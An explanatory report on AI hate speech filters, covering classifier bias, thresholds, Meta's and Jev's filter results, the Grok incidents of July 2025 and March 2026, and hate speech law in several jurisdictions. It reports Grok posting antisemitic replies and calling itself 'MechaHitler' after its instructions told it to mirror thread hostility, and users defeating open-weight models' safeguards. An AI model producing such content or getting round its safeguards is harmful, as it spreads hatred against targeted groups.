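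Developers can also copy a sentence and replace the group, as Google did for ShieldGemma. This works badly for a remark like "Go back where you came from", which is a familiar insult to immigrants but would make little sense if said to retired people.

A deployer who can't retrain the classifier could set a different threshold for each group. Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags 2% of harmless answers about Ruritanians and 0.5% of other harmless answers. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for answers about Ruritanians might lower their rate to 0.5% too. But it might reduce recall for hate speech against Ruritanians from 90% to 75%, so the filter would let through two and a half times as much of it. Separate thresholds can equalise false positives or false negatives across groups, but usually not both.

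The software would also have to identify which group a text is about, which is difficult when the text names two groups or uses a coded name for one. Thresholds can't do much about confident mistakes. Wang and Song found no consistent difference between groups in the models' confidence in their wrong answers, and concluded that changing the confidence threshold would not close the gap for women. MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors.

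Giving the classifier more context seems more promising for reclaimed slurs and quotation. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The classifier's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the probability it assigned to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for contemptuous ones. The classifier had mainly become more lenient, so it would also let through more real insults.

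Similar instructions improved the results of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations also began to repeat the words of the instructions, whichever verdict they gave. A deployer who reads only the explanations could easily mistake this copied wording for an understanding of the new rule.

A filter could instead receive context, for example that the product is a history course or that the user belongs to the group in question. A deployer can easily supply the product's purpose. Information about users is more troublesome, because people can lie about who they are, and many would not want to tell a chatbot their religion or sexual orientation to get help with a task such as editing a poem.

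Better labels address the source of the problem. Mahomed and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on labels from members of marginalised groups made a classifier less biased. Local developers can also build classifiers with categories and examples that suit the languages people use there. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a small multilingual classifier of this kind that separates hate speech into two levels.

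Finding the right labellers is expensive, and they won't always agree. Some members of a group object to a reclaimed slur that others use every day, so the labels from a panel of five may depend on who happened to volunteer. The work can also harm labellers. Hartmann and colleagues point out that paid content moderators often suffer serious mental health problems, and that some earn as little as $1.80 an hour. Chance and Chang's 300 posts required at least 1,500 judgements, all from people reading slurs against their own community.

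## How much automated hate speech does a filter prevent?

An output filter can stop most of the hate speech that a model still writes after refusal training. It is much less certain that filters reduce the total amount of hate speech people make with AI, because anyone blocked by a filter can try another model.

### What a filter adds to refusal training

The most direct evidence comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which compares Llama 3 405B, the company's largest model at the time, with and without the guard model Llama Guard 3. Llama 3 already had refusal training, so the differences show what the filter added.

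| Where the filter ran | Change in hateful answers | Change in harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | −36% | +95% |
| Output only | −82% | +25% |
| Both | −91% | +102% |

The output filter removed far more hate speech than the input filter, probably because many requests that lead to hateful answers look harmless, as the landlord's did. For suicide and self-harm, the input filter did better, cutting violations by 62%, compared with 31% for the output filter.

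Suppose a model writes 200 hateful answers per million and wrongly refuses 10,000 harmless requests. At these percentages, the output filter would prevent 164 of the hateful answers and cause 2,500 more refusals. Adding the input filter would prevent only 18 more hateful answers and cause another 7,700 refusals. Meta's refusal figures are for a filter that checks for every kind of harm on its list, so a filter for hate alone should cause fewer refusals.

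The test may have been very small, because all three reductions in hate speech would fit a sample of 11 hateful answers, of which the filters would have stopped 4, 9 and 10. Across all kinds of harm, the output filter cut violations by 75% in English, 60% in German, 39% in Thai and 34% in Italian.

A filter prevents more hate speech when the model behind it refuses fewer harmful requests. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put filters around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that answered nearly three quarters of their harmful requests. Their classifier, Jev, is a general model that answers a developer's yes-or-no question with a probability. They tested with 720 harmful requests of many kinds and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo.

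| Arrangement | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests not answered |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Strict input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Lenient input filter | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Lenient input filter, plus output filter for doubtful cases | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The output filter seems to add very little here. It stopped 13 answers, seven harmful and six harmless. But the lenient input filter had already blocked 661 of the 720 harmful requests, so the output filter checked only 36 answers to such requests. The test also counts any answer to a harmful request as a failure, even a harmless one that an output filter should let through. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful requests and found that six were harmless.

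In DeepMind's 2021 experiment, the output filter prevented less toxicity when the model had been trained on cleaned data, because the model produced less of it without the filter. GPT-5-nano wrote no hate speech in the 2026 replication of HateBench, so anything a filter blocked would have been a false positive.

The share of hate speech that a filter catches may also fall as refusal training improves. A well-trained model declines to write open insults, so the hostile text it still writes is more likely to be polite and indirect, the kind that classifiers often missed in SoftHateBench. Meta's 82% is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much a filter would help with a current model.

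### Grok in July 2025

Refusal training can also fail suddenly. Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each request. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new instructions told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Another line told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated (NPR, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*).

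On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies in which it linked Jewish surnames to extremist activism, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". U.S. senators and representatives later wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

That evening, a statement on Grok's account said xAI was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). xAI also deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. For a while Grok posted only images, according to The Decoder's *Grok praised Hitler and spread anti-Semitic memes following a recent update*. Some of the antisemitic posts were still online at that point.

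The next day, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave a fuller explanation in its apology that Friday, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update had accidentally restored some old instructions, which told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. As a result, Grok adopted the hostility of whatever thread it was in. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, then removed the old code and restructured the system.

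The timing fits xAI's account, because the worst posts came within a day of the update. But the weekend's new instructions were also in force on 8 July, so outsiders can't tell how much each set contributed.

A few sentences of instructions were enough to undo Grok's training. A separate output filter doesn't receive those instructions, so they would not have affected it. The filter would probably have blocked Grok's open praise of Hitler, but it might well have missed replies that used a stock phrase antisemites use when they see a Jewish surname. The phrase contains no slur and names no group, so a classifier that received Grok's reply without the rest of the thread would have had almost no evidence that the reply was antisemitic.

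### What became of xAI's measure

xAI did not explain how it was banning hate speech before Grok posted, and it didn't reply when PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that published Czopek's article, asked what it was doing about hate speech. The measure could have been a classifier, a word list or simply the pause in text replies. During the pause, the absence of new hateful text showed nothing about whether a filter worked.

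The fixes xAI described were to Grok's code and instructions. About a week later, its new model, Grok 4, sometimes answered "MechaHitler" when asked for its surname, because it had searched the web and found the meme. xAI responded by changing the instructions again, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

The ADL tested six chatbots, including Grok, between August and October 2025 for *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* reports that Grok scored lowest, with 21 out of 100, and Claude highest, with 80. The score measures how well a chatbot recognises and rebuts antisemitic and extremist ideas. A chatbot can score badly without writing hate speech, so the result is weak evidence about a filter on Grok's posts.

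Harris (2026), in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, reports that X users were getting hateful replies from Grok in March 2026 by asking for "vulgar" comments. Some replies attacked Islam and Hinduism in racist terms, and others were about football disasters. One blamed Liverpool fans for the deaths at Hillsborough stadium, although an inquest had found that the victims were unlawfully killed.

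A correctly working hate speech filter could have let the football posts through, because supporting a club isn't a protected characteristic. The racist replies about religion are harder to excuse. If xAI still had a filter in place eight months after its announcement, the filter either missed them or had a threshold that allowed them.

Sky News saw other requests for vulgar comments go unanswered, according to DIGIT. This suggests some restriction, but the cause could be a filter, refusal training or a technical fault. Vibe 107.6's *Elon Musk's X grilled over appalling and offensive Grok posts on Hillsborough* reports that an X executive, Wifredo Fernández, told British MPs that the company had "actioned" the posts and that its engineers were investigating. LBC reported that many of the posts were gone, but knew of no announced change to Grok's protections. Without figures from xAI on how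 many replies it blocks, nobody outside the company can work out how much hate speech the July 2025 measure has prevented.

### Models that run without a filter

Even a perfect filter on Grok would not affect text from other models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, as the maker of GPT-4chan did in 2022, and leave out the filter. Companies that release such models usually recommend a filter. In its documents for the Llama 4 models, Meta advises building them into a larger system with protections such as Llama Guard, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Deployers still decide whether to do so, as they do with hosted services like OpenAI's.

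Users can undo the refusal training in a model they download. According to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'*, researchers tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that the built-in safeguards of every one could be defeated. Determined users can also reword a request or switch to a more permissive model.

Some downloadable models readily produce hate speech. ADL's *The Safety Divide* (December 2025) tested 17 of them on ten antisemitic or dangerous prompts, ten times each. None of the models ever refused a prompt about an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. A prompt asking for Holocaust denial produced harmful content 14% of the time.

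But the study is weak evidence that downloadable models are worse than hosted ones. OpenAI's GPT-5, which people can use only through a hosted service, gave harmful answers 26% of the time, compared with 5% for Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1. The method may partly explain this result. The researchers searched the answers for words such as "kill" and "racist", so an answer that called a claim racist could count as harmful. They also reviewed answers by hand, but they warn that some may still be misclassified, and they call the work exploratory.

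### AI-generated hate in circulation

People's posts show more directly which tools they use. For CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), analysts collected 307 AI-generated posts published on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X between January 2025 and February 2026. Together, the posts had more than 30 million views. War between Israel and Iran set off a wave of such material in June 2025, and nearly all the posts date from that month or later.

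The report names OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, which make videos, and Suno, which makes songs. A press release from CyberWell (2026) adds Grok. All four are mainstream products whose owners prohibit hate speech. Neither document gives the number of posts from each tool.

CyberWell is a nonprofit that campaigns for platforms to remove more antisemitic content, and it advises several of them on moderation. It therefore has an interest in showing that the problem is serious, though that doesn't make its examples wrong. It found the posts with keywords and detection software, then had analysts check them. A search like this can prove that such posts exist and spread, but not what share of all antisemitic posts are AI-generated or how fast their number is growing.

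The way the analysts recognised AI-generated posts also affects which tools appear in the report. They relied on platform labels, watermarks, captions and visible signs of artificial images. Sora's videos had a watermark, so they were easy to identify. The analysts were more likely to miss an unwatermarked video from a downloaded model, and AI-written text usually has no visible mark. The report is therefore not enough to determine whether most producers of hateful content use mainstream tools, and it contains almost no evidence about text.

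Other evidence confirms that mainstream video tools could produce this material. *Despite safeguards, AI video tools produce Jew-hatred, violent content, ADL says* (JNS) reports that the ADL tried 50 prompts on Veo 3, two versions of Sora and a tool from Hedra, and got hateful videos at least 40% of the time. *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (Swindle, 2025) reports that monitoring groups have seen extremists using such apps, and shows Sora videos as an example.

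A few pieces of hate speech that get past a filter can reach a large audience. One Instagram account made about 17 of the posts in CyberWell's collection (5.5%), and these drew roughly 5.6 million views (18.6% of the total). A large part of the collection is copies of a single song by one creator, which other users spread across all the platforms.

A filter is a much bigger obstacle to flooding a forum than to making one thing that other people will share. If a filter catches 80% of hateful outputs and its mistakes are independent, somebody who wants one hateful song needs five attempts on average. Somebody who wants 15,000 different forum posts, as many as the GPT-4chan bots wrote in a day, needs about 75,000 attempts, and the company can notice the account from the 60,000 that are flagged.

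### Casual users and committed ones

Supporters argue that filters make casual misuse harder and catch hate speech that the user never wanted. The landlord, for example, did not ask for an insult to Ruritanians, and would be unlikely to look for another model if a filter blocked it. This argument does not depend on filters stopping committed propagandists.

Both Grok episodes give this argument some support. In July 2025 the company's own instructions caused much of the trouble, and in March 2026 people needed only to tag the chatbot and ask it to be vulgar. Many would presumably have lost interest if it hadn't replied. The ADL's test of six chatbots also found unwanted output in ordinary use. The chatbots did worst at summarising documents, where they sometimes passed on arguments for hateful theories without warning. An output filter could catch some of these summaries, but it might also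 stop a researcher from getting an accurate summary of a hateful document.

Critics reply that filters mostly hinder legitimate users, while people who are serious about producing hate speech go elsewhere. Good evidence supports the first claim. Meta's output filter raised refusals of harmless requests by a quarter, and nearly half of the answers that Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter blocked were harmless. When hate speech is as rare as it is in ChatGPT, even an accurate filter can block more harmless answers than hateful ones.

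Critics might also cite a finding that affects people who answer hate speech online. *Is Safer Better?* (2024) compared a language model's replies to hateful posts with and without safety guardrails. The replies written without guardrails were better argued and no less safe. With guardrails, the model tended to write kind-sounding appeals with little argument. Some safety measures can therefore weaken these replies, but a filter that only blocks finished text doesn't make the text bland. The finding counts more against how developers steer the model than against output filters.

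The claim that committed producers switch to unfiltered models has less support. They clearly can, since these models are free, but the extremists that watchdogs have observed often used Sora and similar apps, perhaps because these made better videos or were easier to use. If mainstream tools blocked more, some of these people would switch tools and some would give up, but the evidence doesn't show how many would do each.

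That missing number largely determines how much hate speech a filter prevents overall:

hate speech prevented = hateful answers blocked − hateful answers that users then get elsewhere

The invented chatbot's filter catches 900 hateful answers a day. If users wanted 500 of them and found substitutes for 80% of those, they would replace 400 of the 900, and the filter would prevent the other 500. If users wanted all 900 and replaced 80%, it would prevent only 180. A company could partly estimate how many answers users replace by checking how often they reword a blocked request and how often they leave, but it can't see what they do on somebody else's model.

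OpenAI's closure of Sora in March 2026 offers a rough test. A drop in hateful AI videos afterwards would suggest that many of their makers depended on a convenient tool, but the critics would have a stronger case if the same accounts carried on with other tools. CyberWell's collection can't show which happened because it ends in February 2026.

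## What do laws require filters to block or leave alone?

Few laws order a company to keep hate speech out of a chatbot's answers, though China's rules do so directly. The European Union and Britain require certain online services to reduce illegal hate speech, but these duties cover only some chatbots. In the United States, most hate speech is legal, so the government can rarely make anyone block it.

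### Legal definitions

Most laws against hate speech are narrower than the definitions vendors write for their filters. The main international rule is Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined. The United States joined on condition that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech its constitution protects.

| Law | What it covers | Grounds | Further conditions |
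|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20(2) of the Covenant | Advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence | Nationality, race, religion | States must prohibit it by law |
| EU Framework Decision of 2008 | Public incitement to violence or hatred, and some denial of genocide | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin | Intent; countries may limit the crime to threatening, abusive or insulting conduct, or conduct likely to disturb public order |
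| Germany, section 130 of the Criminal Code | Inciting hatred, calling for violence, degrading attacks on human dignity, denying Nazi crimes | Nationality, race, religion, ethnic origin, and other "sections of the population" | For most of these offences, the statement must be capable of disturbing the public peace |
| England and Wales, Public Order Act 1986 | Stirring up hatred | Race (including nationality), religion, sexual orientation | For race, insulting words can be enough if hatred is intended or likely; for the other two, the words must be threatening and the hatred intended |
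| United States, First Amendment | No general hate speech offence | None | The government can still punish threats and incitement to imminent lawless action |

The Framework Decision sets a minimum for EU countries, and Germany goes beyond it. Its law covers "sections of the population", which can include groups such as disabled people, whom the EU minimum leaves out. German law also exempts teaching, research, art and reporting on history from several of these offences, an exception that most of the vendors' definitions lack.

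The Rabat Plan of Action, drawn up in 2012 by experts convened by the UN human rights office, gives courts six factors for deciding whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime. These are the social and political context, the speaker's position, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the words, how far they spread, and how likely they are to cause harm. An output filter can assess the content and form, and perhaps a little of the context if it receives the conversation. It checks the text before anyone publishes it, so the text has no audience yet, and the language model has no obvious intent. At best, therefore, a filter can flag text that would be illegal if somebody published it in certain circumstances.

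The landlord's notice about Ruritanians probably doesn't stir up enough hatred to be a crime in Germany or England. In the United States, the government couldn't punish the landlord just for calling Ruritanians dishonest. However, the US Fair Housing Act bans housing advertisements that exclude people by national origin, such as "Ruritanians need not apply". A politer notice saying the flat is "not available to Ruritanians" would be just as unlawful, but a hate speech classifier might give it a low score.

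### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not define hate speech. It counts content as illegal if EU law or a member country's law does. Its duties apply mainly to services that carry other people's content, such as social networks. These services must act on reports of illegal posts and give users reasons when they remove posts. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) bases the case against X on Articles 34 and 35, which set out these duties on systemic risks.

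A chatbot built into a very large platform is subject to the platform's duties, as Grok is on X. One that searches the web might also count as a search engine. A chatbot that only answers one user in private fits neither category well, because no other user supplied the text it displays. The right to be given reasons probably doesn't help its users either, because that right applies when a social network removes a user's post, and a blocked answer isn't something the user posted.

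The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has asked X about hate speech from Grok but hasn't penalised the company for it. In September 2025 it sent X questions that covered Grok's antisemitic posts from that summer, according to IT-Online. A request like this gathers information and doesn't accuse the company of a breach.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok on X on 26 January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), lists concerns about illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's wellbeing. Hate speech can be illegal content, but the announcement doesn't mention it. The Commission is also checking whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding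 them to the platform. An investigation from December 2023 covers how X handles illegal content in general.

A central question is whether X had to include Grok in its risk assessments. EU officials told RTÉ that the company seems to regard Grok as a separate entity. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If so, X should have assessed the risk of hateful replies before July 2025. The investigation was still undecided when the article appeared on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle also warns that if the Commission can't enforce the law over child abuse images, which are the most clearly illegal, it will struggle with more contested content. Hate speech is one example, since its legality can depend on the country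 and the context.

The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for deceptive blue check marks, poor transparency about advertising and too little access to data for researchers, none of which concerned hate speech. It accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still trying to have the fine annulled, and the US Justice Department has backed X in court, Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

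The closest thing to a hate speech case against Grok is a French criminal investigation of X, which also covers sexual deepfakes and the platform's algorithms. Paris prosecutors added Holocaust denial by Grok to the investigation in November 2025 and searched X's Paris offices in February 2026.

The EU's AI Act has no ban on hate speech comparable to its bans on social scoring and, since December 2026, on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks, and the act's preamble mentions "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" as a possible one. But the code of practice that OpenAI, Google and others signed in 2025 names only four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hate speech isn't among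 them, though a developer can add it to its assessment.

### Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to take active steps against "priority offences". These include racially or religiously aggravated public order offences, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). The act also requires services to consider users' freedom of expression when they choose safety measures, so blocking everything doubtful isn't automatically the safest course.

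According to the regulator, Ofcom (2026), the act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can't interact with one another, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even on a service that the act covers, the duties on illegal content apply only to what users share with one another or find through search.

If the landlord's chatbot writes the notice about Ruritanians without searching the web, the act's duties on illegal content don't apply to that answer. They might apply if the chatbot searched other housing advertisements first. Once the landlord posts the notice on a site where users share advertisements, the site has the same duties as if the landlord had written it. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirms that AI-generated content shared by users is regulated like content made by people.

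Ofcom has been investigating X since 12 January 2026 over sexual images rather than hate speech. It has said it can't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Ofcom ran its own tests of Grok on X in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. By the latest update, on 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and related complaints procedures. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional finding against X.

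Ofcom has dealt with hate speech on X separately from its Grok investigation, according to Figueiredo's *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (2026). In May 2026 X promised to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Ofcom (2026) accepted these commitments, and X will send it figures every quarter for a year. X met the targets in its first report, but Ofcom remained concerned about illegal hate content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

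Targets for reviewing reports do little about a malfunctioning chatbot. In July 2025, Grok reportedly posted a neo-Nazi trope at a rate of more than 100 times an hour. At that rate, a chatbot could post it 2,400 times in the 24 hours that X may take, on average, to review a report. An output filter acts before a post appears, but X's commitments don't require a filter.

The government plans to bring standalone chatbots under the act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to do this, and on 8 December they opened a consultation on how to use it. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers propose a new category of AI services, which Ofcom would oversee. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations should follow later that year, according to Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government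 seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of their chatbots writing something illegal. Fines could reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The regulations may not cover hate speech. The government's examples are child sexual abuse material, intimate images, fraud, terrorism, suicide and self-harm. But the new power extends to all illegal AI-generated content and to AI services that facilitate priority offences, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. Some hate offences are on the priority list, so ministers could include hate offences without another act of Parliament.

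### China

China's rules are the most specific about what a chatbot may write. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They forbid content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, as well as content that incites people to subvert the state or harms the country's image. A filter that complies with them therefore has to block some political speech as well as hate speech. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

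TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, explains how companies should test their services. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document requires a list of at least 10,000 keywords covering 17 risks. Nine of the risks are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender, age or health. The other eight include ethnic hatred, subversion and terrorism.

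The company also needs three sets of test questions: at least 2,000 covering all the risks in the document, at least 500 that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer. The last set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and age, so a company can't pass just by avoiding sensitive subjects.

| Test | Minimum number of questions drawn | Result needed to pass |
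|---|---|---|
| Answers to general risk questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

With these minimum samples, a chatbot can pass even if it gives 100 unacceptable answers to risky questions, answers 15 forbidden questions and refuses 15 legitimate ones. The limit on wrongful refusals is unusual, since the EU and British rules set no numerical limit. But the authorities influence which questions count as legitimate, so the limit does more to protect ordinary users from mistaken refusals than to protect critics of the government.

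The tests cover the whole service, so a refusal can come from either the model or a filter. But companies must have a keyword list, even if a better classifier makes it unnecessary.

### The United States

The First Amendment prevents the government from punishing speech merely because it is hateful. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish calls for lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering trademarks that disparage groups, because the government can't ban ideas for being offensive. A law requiring chatbots to block insults to nationalities would almost certainly fail if courts treated a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

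The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so OpenAI or Google can block far more than any legislature could ban. Section 230, a federal law, also shields services that restrict material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. These laws give companies considerable legal freedom to filter hate speech but don't require them to.

The federal government can also set conditions as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them. The order doesn't ban hate speech filters, and it has no direct effect on products for other customers.

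The order could still affect how vendors set their filters. One of its complaints is that a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but agreed to make them for people of other races. A classifier that blocked praise of some groups more readily than others might draw a similar complaint, even if the cause was unbalanced training data rather than ideology. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relies mainly on paperwork. Agencies must obtain the vendor's acceptable use rules, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way for users to report bad answers.

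State laws add little on hate speech as such. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI systems deliberately designed to incite violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The law requires intent, so a chatbot that insults Ruritanians because its filter failed wouldn't normally break it. California passed a milder law requiring social networks to report how they define and moderate hate speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced companies to state opinions on a controversial subject. States may have similar difficulty making chatbot developers publish their definitions.

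### Who is responsible for what a chatbot writes

Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech. Companies can argue that they express their own choices through training, instructions and filters, much as a newspaper does through editing. They can also argue that users have a right to receive the answers. Opponents can reply that nobody at the company chose the particular sentence or knew about it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

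It is also unclear whether American companies are liable for their chatbots' answers. Section 230 generally protects a website from claims over what somebody else wrote, but a chatbot writes its own text, so the protection may not apply. Losing that protection would matter less for hate speech than for lies about individuals, because American law gives people almost no claim over an insult to a whole nationality. A developer is more likely to face a claim if its chatbot threatens someone, defames a named person or helps a landlord discriminate against tenants.

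In Europe, more hate speech is a crime, but the crimes usually require intent. A prosecutor would struggle to show that xAI's staff meant to publish a particular reply they hadn't read. Duties to assess and reduce risks are useful to regulators partly because regulators can then penalise a company for poor safeguards without proving what anyone intended.

Civil courts may hold companies responsible more readily. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg provisionally barred xAI from repeating a false statement that Grok had posted about a campaign group. In June 2026 the British MP Jess Asato sued xAI at the High Court over sexualised images of her that users had made with Grok. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as the first high-profile British test of a developer's liability for output. Asato's claims concern privacy and data protection,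 so a ruling in her favour wouldn't automatically cover insults against a group.

### One answer in several countries

Suppose a chatbot, at a user's request, writes a social media post claiming that the Holocaust never happened. Publishing the post in Germany is a crime if it is done in a way that could disturb the public peace. Many other European countries also criminalise Holocaust denial. England has no specific law against it, so a prosecutor would need another offence, such as stirring up racial hatred or sending a grossly offensive message. In the United States, the post is protected speech. International law doesn't resolve the difference. The UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights said in 2011 that countries should not punish opinions about historical facts.

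A company with a single worldwide filter could follow the strictest law everywhere. For Holocaust denial, this would do little harm to legitimate users if the filter allowed history lessons. But the same policy would extend laws that protect governments from criticism to users in other countries. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan and others. A filter that followed Turkish law everywhere would stop an American user from writing similar things about Erdoğan.

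Filters could also apply different rules by country. The software could estimate the user's location from their internet connection and give a policy-reading classifier the policy for that country. Platforms already restrict content by country. X's commitments to Ofcom include withholding the accounts of banned terrorist organisations in the UK only, and Ofcom noted when announcing its Grok investigation that platforms can protect people in Britain without removing content elsewhere (nen.press, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*).

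Filtering by country works less well for a chatbot than for a social network. A network can hide a post from users in Germany for as long as the post is online. A chatbot checks the text once, and a user in Texas can then copy it to a German forum. Users can also disguise their location. The company would have to keep policies up to date for dozens of countries and test each one separately.

To apply a country's law, a filter also needs to know what the text is for. A history teacher in Berlin might ask for the same post so that a class can critique its claims. German law has an exception for teaching, but a filter that received only the finished post couldn't tell whether a teacher or a propagandist had asked for it.

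## Who should decide what a filter blocks?

Laws leave most decisions about hate speech filters to private companies. Vendors write the definitions, labellers apply them to examples, and deployers set the thresholds. Users usually don't know which rule a filter applied to them and have nobody to appeal to when it makes a mistake.

### The people behind one blocked answer

Suppose a Ruritanian student asks a chatbot for help with a speech about growing up abroad. The model drafts a paragraph with the line, "At school they told me that Ruritanians are dishonest." The filter blocks the answer, and the student sees a message saying the chatbot can't show it.

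The vendor's policy staff had defined hate speech without an exception for quotation. Labellers had applied that definition to thousands of texts, and perhaps three out of five labellers had called a similar quotation hateful. The vendor's engineers had trained a classifier on those labels and judged it good enough to release. The company that built the chatbot had kept the default threshold and written the message.

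None of these people meant to stop a Ruritanian from quoting an insult to Ruritanians, but none of them can easily correct the mistake. The deployer can make the filter less strict but usually can't rewrite the vendor's definition. The vendor doesn't deal with the student, who may not know that a filter was involved.

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, found that several providers explain why they refuse a request and allow appeals when they suspend an account. But the right to appeal a suspension doesn't help someone when a filter has only removed one paragraph from a speech.

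### How Perspective became the standard

One company's definition can also spread far beyond its original purpose. Google's Perspective, built to score newspaper comments for toxicity, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested Perspective, 140 used it as a measuring tool and 18 were critiques. Among those 140 papers, 50 studied online discussion, 29 cleaned training data and 61 tested language models.

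Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions let labellers call a comment toxic if either part was true. Researchers who relied on the published definition were therefore measuring something broader than they thought.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used set of tests. A developer could have mistaken such a change in scores for an improvement in their model.

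Another problem arose when developers used Perspective both to clean training data and to grade the finished model. If cleaning removes harmless sentences about gay people, the model learns to write less about them. Perspective may then give the model a better toxicity score, which hides the mistake made in cleaning.

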